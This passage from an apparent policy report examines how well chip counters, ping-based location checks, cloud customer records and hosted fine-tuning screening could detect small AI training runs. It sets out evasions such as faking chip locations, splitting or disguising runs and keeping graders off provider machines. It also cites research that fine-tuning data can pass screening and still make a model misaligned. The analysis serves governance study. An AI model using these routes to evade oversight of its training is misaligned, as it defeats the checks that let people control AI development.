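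Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings included Qwen3-8B, so their detector would probably have detected the training in both the farming project and the military one, but its output would have been the same for both. An alarm also does not prove that anyone has produced a new model. Kimpson's software flagged every window of a run that went through all the steps of training but discarded each update, leaving the model unchanged.

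Physical measurements can sometimes reveal more than this. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from how a mixture-of-experts model routed tokens to its experts. A monitor might eventually recover part of the training data in a similar way, but that would remove the privacy that makes chip monitoring acceptable to cloud customers.

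## What chip location checks can reveal

Inspectors have to find a chip before they can attach a probe to it or read its counters. Governments want location checks mainly to stop smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report on a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At the same price per chip, the 16 chips in run B would be worth about $600,000.

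### From delay to distance

The leading method is ping-based location verification, also known as delay-based verification. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, checks a chip in four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number over the internet.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and immediately sends back the result.
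3. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
4. The landmark converts the time this took into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for about 100 km of distance. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends it a message, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

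Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a reply from one of them in 2 milliseconds. If the signal travelled through fibre, the chip is within 200 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, or about 17 milliseconds by radio, which travels at about 300 km per millisecond. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up enough to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. This is why Brass and Aarne, in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024), consider the method harder to fool than GPS, although GPS is much more precise.

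### Why the real circle is larger

The calculation assumes a straight cable and no delays. Real cables take detours, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If these delays add 8 milliseconds to the 2-millisecond reply from Singapore, the circle's radius grows from 200 km to 1,000 km. The chip is still inside the circle, but its location is less certain. A 40-millisecond reply would give a circle with a 4,000 km radius, which includes both Singapore and Shenzhen, so it could not show which city the chip is in. Measurements from several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

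An operator can also assume a slower, more realistic signal speed. *AI Compute Governance*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, works through a case with a 6-millisecond limit. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip could be up to 600 km away. If every kilometre instead takes 0.03 milliseconds, six times as long, the maximum falls to 100 km. However, a chip on an unusually fast connection could be outside this smaller circle. The proposal also notes that every export-sensitive chip would need a trusted server nearby, which could be expensive.

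According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of chip location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. This is precise enough to tell most countries apart, but not two data centres in the same city. A maker of security processors quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* described a coarser check, confirming that a chip is in North America rather than northeast Asia.

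The signature is another weak point, because a smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key could have a device in Singapore sign the replies while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by small quirks in its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

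### Inspections and owners' statements

An inspector who visits a data centre can read the serial numbers on the chips without having to trust the network. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes inspections as effective but labour-intensive. An inspection also shows where the chips are only on the day of the visit. An owner who knows the date in advance can bring chips back for it.

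Owners can instead sign a statement, called an attestation, that their chips are where they should be. This costs very little but depends on the owner's honesty. Investigators can later compare the statement with other evidence, and signing a false one may itself be an offence.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compared ways of tracking chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings and physical inspections did best, ahead of other location methods, inventory software, video inspections, and inspections of chips that owners mail in. Pings cost less than inspections when there are many chips, so the team recommended a central ping system, with inspectors following up suspicious results. CSET reached the same conclusion in a companion cost-benefit analysis, which found that a small number of inspections would be enough.

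The two think tanks describe the cost differently. Brass and Aarne estimated that a scheme using only new software would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and IAPS suggested combining it with a central chip registry. CSET judged the cost feasible but "non-trivial". The difference may come partly from what each system includes. In CSET's version, an independent organisation runs the servers, and a single body tracks every chip's intended location, even after several resales.

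CSET expected location checks to help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but warned that the checks' shortcomings had received too little attention. IAPS argues that a check can be worthwhile even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evasion raises their costs. That argument is much stronger for smuggling than for fine-tuning. A smuggler with thousands of chips to move may be sensitive to extra costs, but a developer can rent 16 H100s for run B for about $90 and has no location check to evade.

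### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers software, called Fleet Intelligence, that reports on its chips. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it described it as optional and said that its chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Neoclouds will be able to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS, the US export-control agency, audits them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the new compliance measures as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

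Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips mentioned earlier, though that total includes other companies' chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which chips it will cover or what will happen to a company that refuses.

The customer installs a small software agent on each server. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service but cannot change the server's settings, and its code is public so that customers can check what it collects. Nvidia supports three generations of data-centre chips: Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Chips from the two newer generations can also produce signed evidence that they are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. Nvidia calls this attestation too, but it is a cryptographic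 check, unlike an owner's written statement. This check is not available for the chips in runs B and C.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data that the agent collects from each machine, including its chips' serial numbers, public internet address, software versions and disk space. An internet address gives a rough location, but an owner can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. TechInformed, summarising a Reuters report from December 2025, said that the tool would estimate location from the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The list does not include this delay, but the servers could measure it themselves, so Nvidia may still use it.

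The agent also collects continuous readings of power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. These include all nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. Software installed for location audits could therefore supply data for workload classification, if the readings were frequent enough and the owner had not altered them. Nvidia presents the readings as a way to find faults and wasted capacity, and it mentions only identity and location in its announcement about export controls. Each machine's record has no entry for the customer renting it, the model it is running or the data it is processing.

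### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the bill applied to products in two export classes, 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Class 3A090 covers the advanced chips described earlier, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them.

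*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have one year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether a product had been illegally diverted.

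Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three options for this mechanism: facility inspections, company attestations and location pings. Pings, the strictest option, would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online. As Rehman reads the text, the Commerce Department would choose the method, and any one of the three would be enough. Rehman also objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which could give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

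The chip industry has opposed the bill. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026, the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

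Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. Newsroom America reports that Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the measures. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

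Foster's account is second-hand but plausible. Inspections and signed statements need no new technology, and Nvidia has since required some customers to use its location software. The committee's text also requires only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, which weakens the industry's objection. The criticism that the technology is "untested" is fairer for a large ping system. CSET itself recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS makes any of them mandatory.

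The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the final text had not appeared by 4 December, so the details could still change.

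### Run B in an approved building

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has bought two H100 servers under an export licence and installed Nvidia's software on both. A landmark pings the 16 chips every hour. One afternoon, a customer rents the servers, does run B and downloads the new model. Every chip replies to the pings with a valid signature from the right place, just as it would if the customer were running a chatbot.

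The location record for that afternoon is accurate but contains no sign of the training. More landmarks, more frequent pings or better keys would not reveal it, because the chips never moved. Supporters of the bill present this limit as a privacy protection. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that location pings would not let anyone see what models a chip is training or what data it is processing.

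Voltgrid News notes that a location ping also cannot show who is using a chip, which matters when people rent chips remotely. The customer in this example could be in any country.

An inspection that only counts chips would not detect the run either, since it would find the same 16 chips before and after. The output of a fine-tuning run is also much easier to move than the hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B is a file of about 6 megabytes, small enough to send by email.

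Many chips would never have to report. The committee's version of the bill covers chips in foreign countries, so it would not apply if the customer rented the same servers in Texas. Run A could use an RTX 3090, which falls outside the original bill's export classes and which Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software does not support. The bill might apply to exported RTX 4090s, which are fast enough for class 3A090, but Fleet Intelligence does not support them either. Neither the bill nor Fleet Intelligence would cover a Huawei chip made and sold in China.

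### What location data adds

Location checks can still reveal missing chips. Shavit's inspectors would examine a random sample, which would probably miss a run on eight chips. A ping system can check every enrolled chip, so it would detect even one stolen server when the server's eight chips stopped replying or replied from too far away. This would help if a developer could get chips only by smuggling them. But a chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or in storage. If 1% of the 100,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence stopped replying for these reasons, investigators would have 1,000 chips to account for, more than 60 times as many as run B uses.

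The records could also reveal unexpected concentrations of chips. If 20 small companies each bought 50 chips, supposedly for offices in different cities, and all 1,000 chips replied from within 30 km of one another, somebody might be assembling a cluster in secret. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero in about half a day at 40% utilisation, on the earlier estimate of its FLOP, or in about four days at the much lower utilisation that DeepSeek seems to have achieved. But two servers in one place would not be unusual.

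Finally, a register with verified locations gives inspectors a list of places to visit. They could compare the chips there with sales records, install the sensors described in the previous section or ask the operator for logs. If the chips are for rent, the operator may also know who used them at a given time. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that Congress should focus on this kind of information, including who acquires advanced chips and how they use them. It recommends stricter customer vetting and closer monitoring of cloud services.

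## What cloud customer checks can reveal

In the Malaysian example, the pings could not show who had rented the two servers for run B. The cloud company would at least have a name, because it had opened an account for the customer and billed them. Know-your-customer rules require providers to check that such records are true and, in some versions, to pass them on to a government.

### What the provider knows about run B

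A provider can learn a good deal about a job without reading the customer's files. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, list what cloud companies already hold. The account contains a name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, login times and device identifiers. Customers have to say in advance which chips they want, how many and for how long. To keep their equipment running, providers also measure network traffic and energy use, and some record how busy each chip's processor and memory are. They do not collect a customer's code, training data or settings, which would violate the customer's privacy. (A hosted fine-tuning service is different, because customers send it the training data.)

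For run B, the records might look like this:

| Record | Entry for run B |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Two servers with eight H100s each |
| Time | About two hours |
| Bill | About 30 GPU-hours, or $90 |
| Data coming in | 140 GB for the model, plus up to about 0.4 GB of training text |
| Data going out | 140 GB, if the customer takes the new model away |
| Traffic between the servers | Heavy throughout the run |
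| Power | About 20 kW |

Outgoing data is probably the most informative entry. A 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and a customer who only wanted to run the model would have no reason to send it out. But 140 GB could also be video or a backup, and the customer could avoid the transfer by leaving the fine-tuned model in the provider's storage. A customer who trained only an adapter might send out just a few megabytes.

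Run B's bill would not stand out. Someone who accidentally leaves a rented H100 running from Friday evening to Monday morning uses about twice as many GPU-hours as run B. A company that runs a chatbot on one eight-chip server around the clock uses about 5,800 GPU-hours a month, which costs about $17,000. Using 16 H100s is also ordinary, since the s1 team used the same number to train a model to solve mathematics problems.

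Judging by Rahman and Tajdari's results, a provider that also reads the chips' counters could probably tell that run B was training. The provider would then know who was training something and when.

### Why regulators look to cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, makes the case for using these records. Very few companies can afford the data centres that frontier training requires, so most other developers have to rent computing power from those companies. A regulator could therefore oversee many developers through a few providers that already hold much of the necessary information.

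Heim and colleagues gave cloud providers four roles: securing the models and equipment in their data centres, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers were doing, and sometimes enforcing the rules, for example by cutting off a customer. The first two roles need little information about any particular job. Verification needs much more, and Seferis and Fist report that Heim and colleagues proposed getting it from hardware that would confirm facts about the code or data without revealing the code or data itself. Heim and colleagues estimated that chipmakers would need two to four years to build this into chips and servers.

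The argument is strongest for large training runs, because few companies can supply tens of thousands of connected chips. A run that needs only two servers could use any of a great many suppliers.

The US government proposed a general requirement for cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, but had not adopted it when its AI policy changed in 2025. Seferis and Fist also say that providers are already required to do this, which overstates the position in the United States. A successful card payment is much weaker evidence of identity than a passport or a company registration.

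### What would trigger the American rules

The Commerce Department made that proposal in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden's executive order, which called for these reports, provisionally limited them to models whose training passed its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and ran on a cluster capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s.

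The identity check had no minimum size, so it would have applied to any foreign customer who opened an account to do run B. The run would not have required a training report, because it is far below the threshold and its cluster is about 6,300 times too slow.

The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The revocation left in place the basis for the identity checks, a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

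Congress has concentrated on a gap in export rules that let foreign companies legally rent chips they could not legally import. The gap existed because BIS did not apply its rules to cloud computing, a position it reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap in September 2024, as Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024) describes, but it did not become law.

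The current version is the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*. It passed the House on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it as waiting in the Senate Banking Committee.

The bill has no compute threshold. It covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Run B could meet that test. So could run A, because the definition is not limited to advanced chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the bill authorises the government to extend existing export controls to remote access to American goods, software and technology.

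However, the bill only gives the government the power to require customer checks, so whether providers had to make them would depend on the regulations that followed. If the Secretary limited the regulations to large clusters, they would not cover run B. If they covered small rentals with a dangerous purpose, providers would need some way to learn the purpose, which their records do not contain. Either way, the bill would not cover customers in the United States unless they counted as foreign persons.

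Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse of their services. A provider could report an adaptation run of any size, but only if something made it suspicious. BIS has published warning signs for chip exporters, such as a buyer who gives no installation address, but a customer who rents two servers for an afternoon has no need to give one.

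Of these measures, only the November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is known to be in force. It covers data centres that supply computing to companies from China and certain other countries. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. Run B would use only 2% of the rule's limit.

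According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule requires data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. A data centre that wants to show it is below the limit has to know where its customers are based, possibly including customers as small as run B's. The rule could therefore produce a reliable record of who rented the servers, even though the run would be far too small to require a licence.

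Other details make the limit harder to avoid. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that are linked and share work. A data centre also needs a licence if it changes its business and goes over the limit after the chips have arrived. Those already over the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users, depends on what the chips are for, so a data centre relying on it would have to find out what its customers were doing. However, only a large supplier of computing would need the exemption.

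Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that the Malaysian government is preparing an advisory for data-centre operators after the United States took action against entities in the country. An advisory is weaker than a legal duty, but a warning about particular companies applies whether they spend $90 or $90 million on a rental.

### Why detecting split runs does not help

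A developer facing a compute threshold could divide a large training run into pieces that each fall below it. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a report. The developer could train with one provider, then move the half-trained model to the next, or train copies with several providers at the same time and exchange updates between them. The developer could also disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

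Seferis and Fist argue that providers could detect all of these using records they mostly already have. Their method compares each job's total operations, operations per second and speed of connections between servers with set limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as potential training. The software then adds up each customer's potential training jobs, whether they run one after another or run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

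According to the argument about disguises, a developer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations and data transfers that training needs, so a job above the limits stays above them.

The argument relies on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record the necessary measurements without invading customers' privacy.
- Providers know who their customers are.
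- Providers share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- Developers want a new model within about 18 months, so forcing them to take three years or more is as good as stopping them.

Sharing information is the hardest of these to arrange, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. Seferis and Fist reasoned through the possible evasions but did not test the method on real cloud records. They note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training.

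Seferis and Fist say the method would miss a split run whose parts hardly need to communicate. Researchers have trained models of up to a billion parameters on four separate servers with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic to be noticeable for a frontier model. But if developers could train the experts in a mixture-of-experts model separately and join them at the end, there might be almost no traffic.

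Small runs are a more basic problem because they fall below the limits without being split. For a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Seferis and Fist suggest sorting jobs with a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, calculated from the chips' rated speed. Run B comes to about 10<sup>20</sup> by that measure, roughly one ten-thousandth of the limit. Its 16 chips are also far below the limit on computing speed, which is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s.

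A fast connection between run B's two servers could still put the run in the "potentially training" group. The software would then add its compute to that of the customer's other jobs, and the total would be far below the legal threshold. Even forty copies of run B, as many as FitzGerald and colleagues' military project needed, would total less than 1/20,000 of the threshold. Run C uses a single server, so there is no connection between servers to measure, and the method would label it "non-training". Seferis and Fist write that such a job cannot be AI training, but that is true only of training on the scale they had in mind.

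Lowering the limit would not fix this. A single server with eight H100s reaches 10<sup>20</sup> operations at its rated speed in about three and a half hours, whatever the workload, so a limit low enough to catch run B would also flag almost every business that rents such a server for a day. Seferis and Fist accept some false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, but that reason does not apply to a $90 job.

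The assumptions about providers and time also fail. Far more than ten companies can host run B, and a delay that would ruin a frontier project would hardly matter to someone whose run takes an afternoon.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge part of the problem by listing open-weight models as a failure case, since other researchers have shown that removing a model's safety training can be easy and cheap. They treat it mainly as a concern for future models, arguing that current ones were arguably safe and that dangerous abilities might take, for example, 100 times more compute. Their references are from 2024 or earlier, so they were assessing a much weaker generation of models.

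### What customer checks can still do

If a government has blacklisted a company, a cloud provider can refuse to open an account for it. The provider does not have to recognise training to do this, so the refusal works for a run of any size. This is probably the most useful thing customer checks can do about adaptation runs. It fails if the company uses somebody else's name, and it does not affect developers that no government has listed.

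Records can also help an investigation that starts elsewhere. Suppose the police seize a computer with a harmful model on it, and the file dates suggest somebody trained it one afternoon in March. If the police also have a suspect, a provider could confirm that the suspect rented 16 H100s that afternoon and sent out 140 GB in the evening. This would be good supporting evidence, as long as the provider still had the records.

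Without a suspect, the same records are much less useful. A provider with 10,000 H100s could complete 7,500 jobs the size of run B every day. Investigators would need the date, the amount of data transferred or some other detail to narrow the search.

Providers can also link accounts. Two accounts under different names may share a payment card, a device or an internet address, which could reveal a banned customer coming back or a project spreading its runs over several accounts. Linking accounts at different companies is harder because somebody has to compare the companies' records. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. But under their proposal companies would share records of large jobs only, so run B would not be included.

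### Resellers, small providers and marketplaces

All of these uses depend on the customer being the one who uses the chips. Tan mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The data centre belonged to another company, YTL. If a data centre in this position checked only the company it dealt with, it would record Speedmatrix and miss Alibaba. The November rule addresses this by covering indirect access and requiring data centres to look into ownership. But an independent reseller may have no ownership link to the company it works for, so the data centre would also have to ask whom the reseller serves.

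A reseller that rents out servers by the hour makes this harder still. The data centre operator sees one large customer with a steady bill, of which run B is a small part. Only the reseller has an account for the person who did the run. The January 2024 proposal covered foreign resellers for this reason, but a small reseller may have neither the staff nor much incentive to check documents for a $90 sale.

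Identification is likely to be weakest on peer-to-peer marketplaces, where people rent out their own graphics cards. The owner of an RTX 4090 can see that a job is running but may never learn whose it is. The marketplace itself may have only the customer's email address and a payment record, which may not include a card number if the customer paid in cryptocurrency. Run A costs about 60 cents on such a card, so even a one-dollar identity check would cost more than the run. A marketplace could spread that cost over many rentals by checking each customer once, but a customer could avoid the check by buying a second-hand gaming card and doing run A at home, where no provider would keep a record.

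## What hosted fine-tuning services can see

Hosted fine-tuning services receive their customers' training data, unlike companies that only rent out machines. Service logs are therefore the only one of the five channels where an inspector might read that data to learn what a model is for.

### From upload to use

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains how to train a model to copy example answers. A shop that wants a model to answer customers' questions in its own style would first upload a file of questions, each with the answer it wants. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, which a person could read in a few minutes. Large files need software to review them. At ten seconds a pair, one reviewer would take 950 hours to read the 342,000 question-answer pairs in the Zhejiang University farming project.

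The shop then chooses a base model and a training method. OpenAI also lets customers attach up to 16 notes to a job. All this reveals little, because the same settings could suit shop questions or military ones, and a customer can write anything in a note.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a way of scoring the model's answers. OpenAI calls this a grader and receives it as part of the job. The equivalent in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running and adapting models, is a reward function. According to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, customers can write scoring code that runs on Amazon's Lambda service or have another model judge the answers. A grader can reveal more than the training examples do, because it defines what counts as a good answer. For example, it would show whether a model was being trained to summarise news articles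 fairly or to turn the same articles into propaganda.

Tinker, the fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, may receive less information. According to VentureBeat, customers write their own training procedure in Python, including the formula for the error that training reduces, and Tinker's machines do the heavy computation. A customer could score the model's answers on their own computer and send Tinker only the resulting scores. Thinking Machines would still handle the training text, but it might never receive the scoring rule.

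Training also produces measurements, such as how fast the error is falling, which show whether the model is learning but not what the customer wants it for. The customer's own tests are more informative, because people usually test a model on the work they want it to do. OpenAI used to offer a platform for such tests but scheduled it to close on 30 November 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. Customers who now test with other software still send their test questions to a model on OpenAI's machines, but OpenAI does not necessarily receive the scores.

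Once fine-tuning is finished, the provider can test the new model's answers. OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. According to its March 2025 documentation, Microsoft scans the training data for harmful content and stops the job if it finds any above a set severity. If the job finishes, Microsoft tests the model before the customer can use it.

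The last source of information is the model's everyday use. If the model stays on the provider's machines, every query passes through them. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets a warning and, usually after seven days, loses access. However, OpenAI offers supervised fine-tuning only for the older GPT-4.1 family, so this process, as described, would not cover the shop's model.

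### Keeping the model or handing it over

Some services never release the fine-tuned model. According to Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for researchers, OpenAI's customers can use their fine-tuned models only through OpenAI, while customers of Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, can download the adapter and run it anywhere. Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model* explains that customers can either download the model or leave it on a dedicated Together server.

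Once a customer downloads the model, the provider can no longer see how the customer uses it. Together AI would still know who ordered the run and might still have the training data, but it would receive none of the later queries. It also couldn't tell whether the customer had trained the model further, perhaps on data Together would have rejected.

Once someone has downloaded a model, the provider can only set conditions on its use. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who downloads the company's own models, including people who use modified versions. The company cannot see what happens on a customer's computer, so it would have to learn about a violation from someone else.

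The arrangement that lets a provider observe a customer's activity for longest is becoming less common, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. The platform stopped accepting new customers in May 2026. Since July, only organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to start new jobs, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Microsoft still offered LoRA fine-tuning on its Foundry service in May 2026.

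### What providers keep and for how long

A provider that can inspect data may not do so. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), which govern Tinker, give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to review customers' content, by software or by hand. The company may use that content only to provide the service and comply with the law, and keeps it only as long as those purposes require. Large customers can negotiate a separate agreement that overrides these terms.

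When a customer leaves, it normally has 30 days to download its data, after which the company may delete all of that data. An investigator who arrived six months later might find only what the terms call usage data, meaning technical and diagnostic records without customer content. The company owns these records and may keep them for any lawful purpose. The records most likely to survive are therefore the least informative, and are much like those of a company that rents out raw machines.

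The terms could also reveal a secret investigation to the customer. If a court orders the company to hand over a customer's confidential data, the company has to warn the customer first, unless the law forbids it. A customer with something to hide could then move its work elsewhere.

Amazon is stricter by default. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" approach, which generally denies Amazon's staff access to customers' data, but lists exceptions. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all queries and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review those that software has flagged. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged queries and answers, also for up to 30 days. Some customers can arrange for AWS to keep nothing. AWS does not share the retained material with the models' developers, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could use it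 to study a suspicious Bedrock customer. These rules cover the use of models, and AWS lists no screening of fine-tuning data among them.

Bedrock customers can encrypt a fine-tuned model with their own key. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that Bedrock needs permission to use the key for decryption, so Amazon's software can still access the model. Confidential computing would go further by processing data in a protected part of the chip's memory that the machine's owner cannot read. A provider that offered fine-tuning this way could screen the training data only if the screening software also ran inside the protected area and the customer agreed to that.

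### Reading purpose from the data

A reviewer could have told the farming project from the military one after reading a few training examples. Many datasets are more ambiguous. Suppose a customer uploads 2,000 aerial photographs, each labelled with the position and type of every vehicle. A city might train a model on these same photographs to measure traffic, a relief agency to find out which roads are passable after a flood, and an army to find targets.

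Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's screening would probably stop this job. None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers military use. The closest, violence, covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and a photograph of a car park depicts none of these. The finished model would also pass, since its output is only a count of vehicles, such as four lorries and two cars. Both companies screen for material that is harmful to read or look at, but any harm from this model would depend on what somebody did with its answers.

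More specific labels would help a little. If the customer had labelled battle tanks and missile launchers, a reviewer could rule out a traffic survey, but not a journalist counting losses in a war or a researcher checking compliance with an arms treaty. A grader might help more, because one that rewards an accurate total for each road suggests a survey, while one that rewards precise coordinates for a single vehicle suggests that somebody wants to find it. Later queries could be the best evidence if they were fresh images from a war zone, but the provider would see them only after the model was in use, and only if it stayed on the provider's machines.

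The provider can also ask customers what they are doing. AWS may email a Bedrock customer whose activity looks like a violation and suspend the account if nobody replies. A customer can lie, but the provider can compare the answer with the customer's identity and the model's later use. For example, if a company said it was counting traffic for a city but its images came from another country's border, the provider could ask it to explain the mismatch.

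The content can therefore narrow down the possible purposes and sometimes reveals the actual one. However, a military purpose like the Korean team's is not in itself a violation.

### What screening misses

Automated screening misses some harmful jobs and rejects some harmless ones. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complained that a model for planning data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier model trained with the same data and settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. This is one user's account, but it shows that a harmless job can fail because the provider's tests have changed.

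Harmful fine-tuning jobs can pass screening. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that checking examples one at a time is fundamentally limited as a defence against misuse. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that training data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

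Defenders can respond by examining many examples together instead of one at a time. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, the version of the UK research presented at NeurIPS in 2025, recommends work on such defences.

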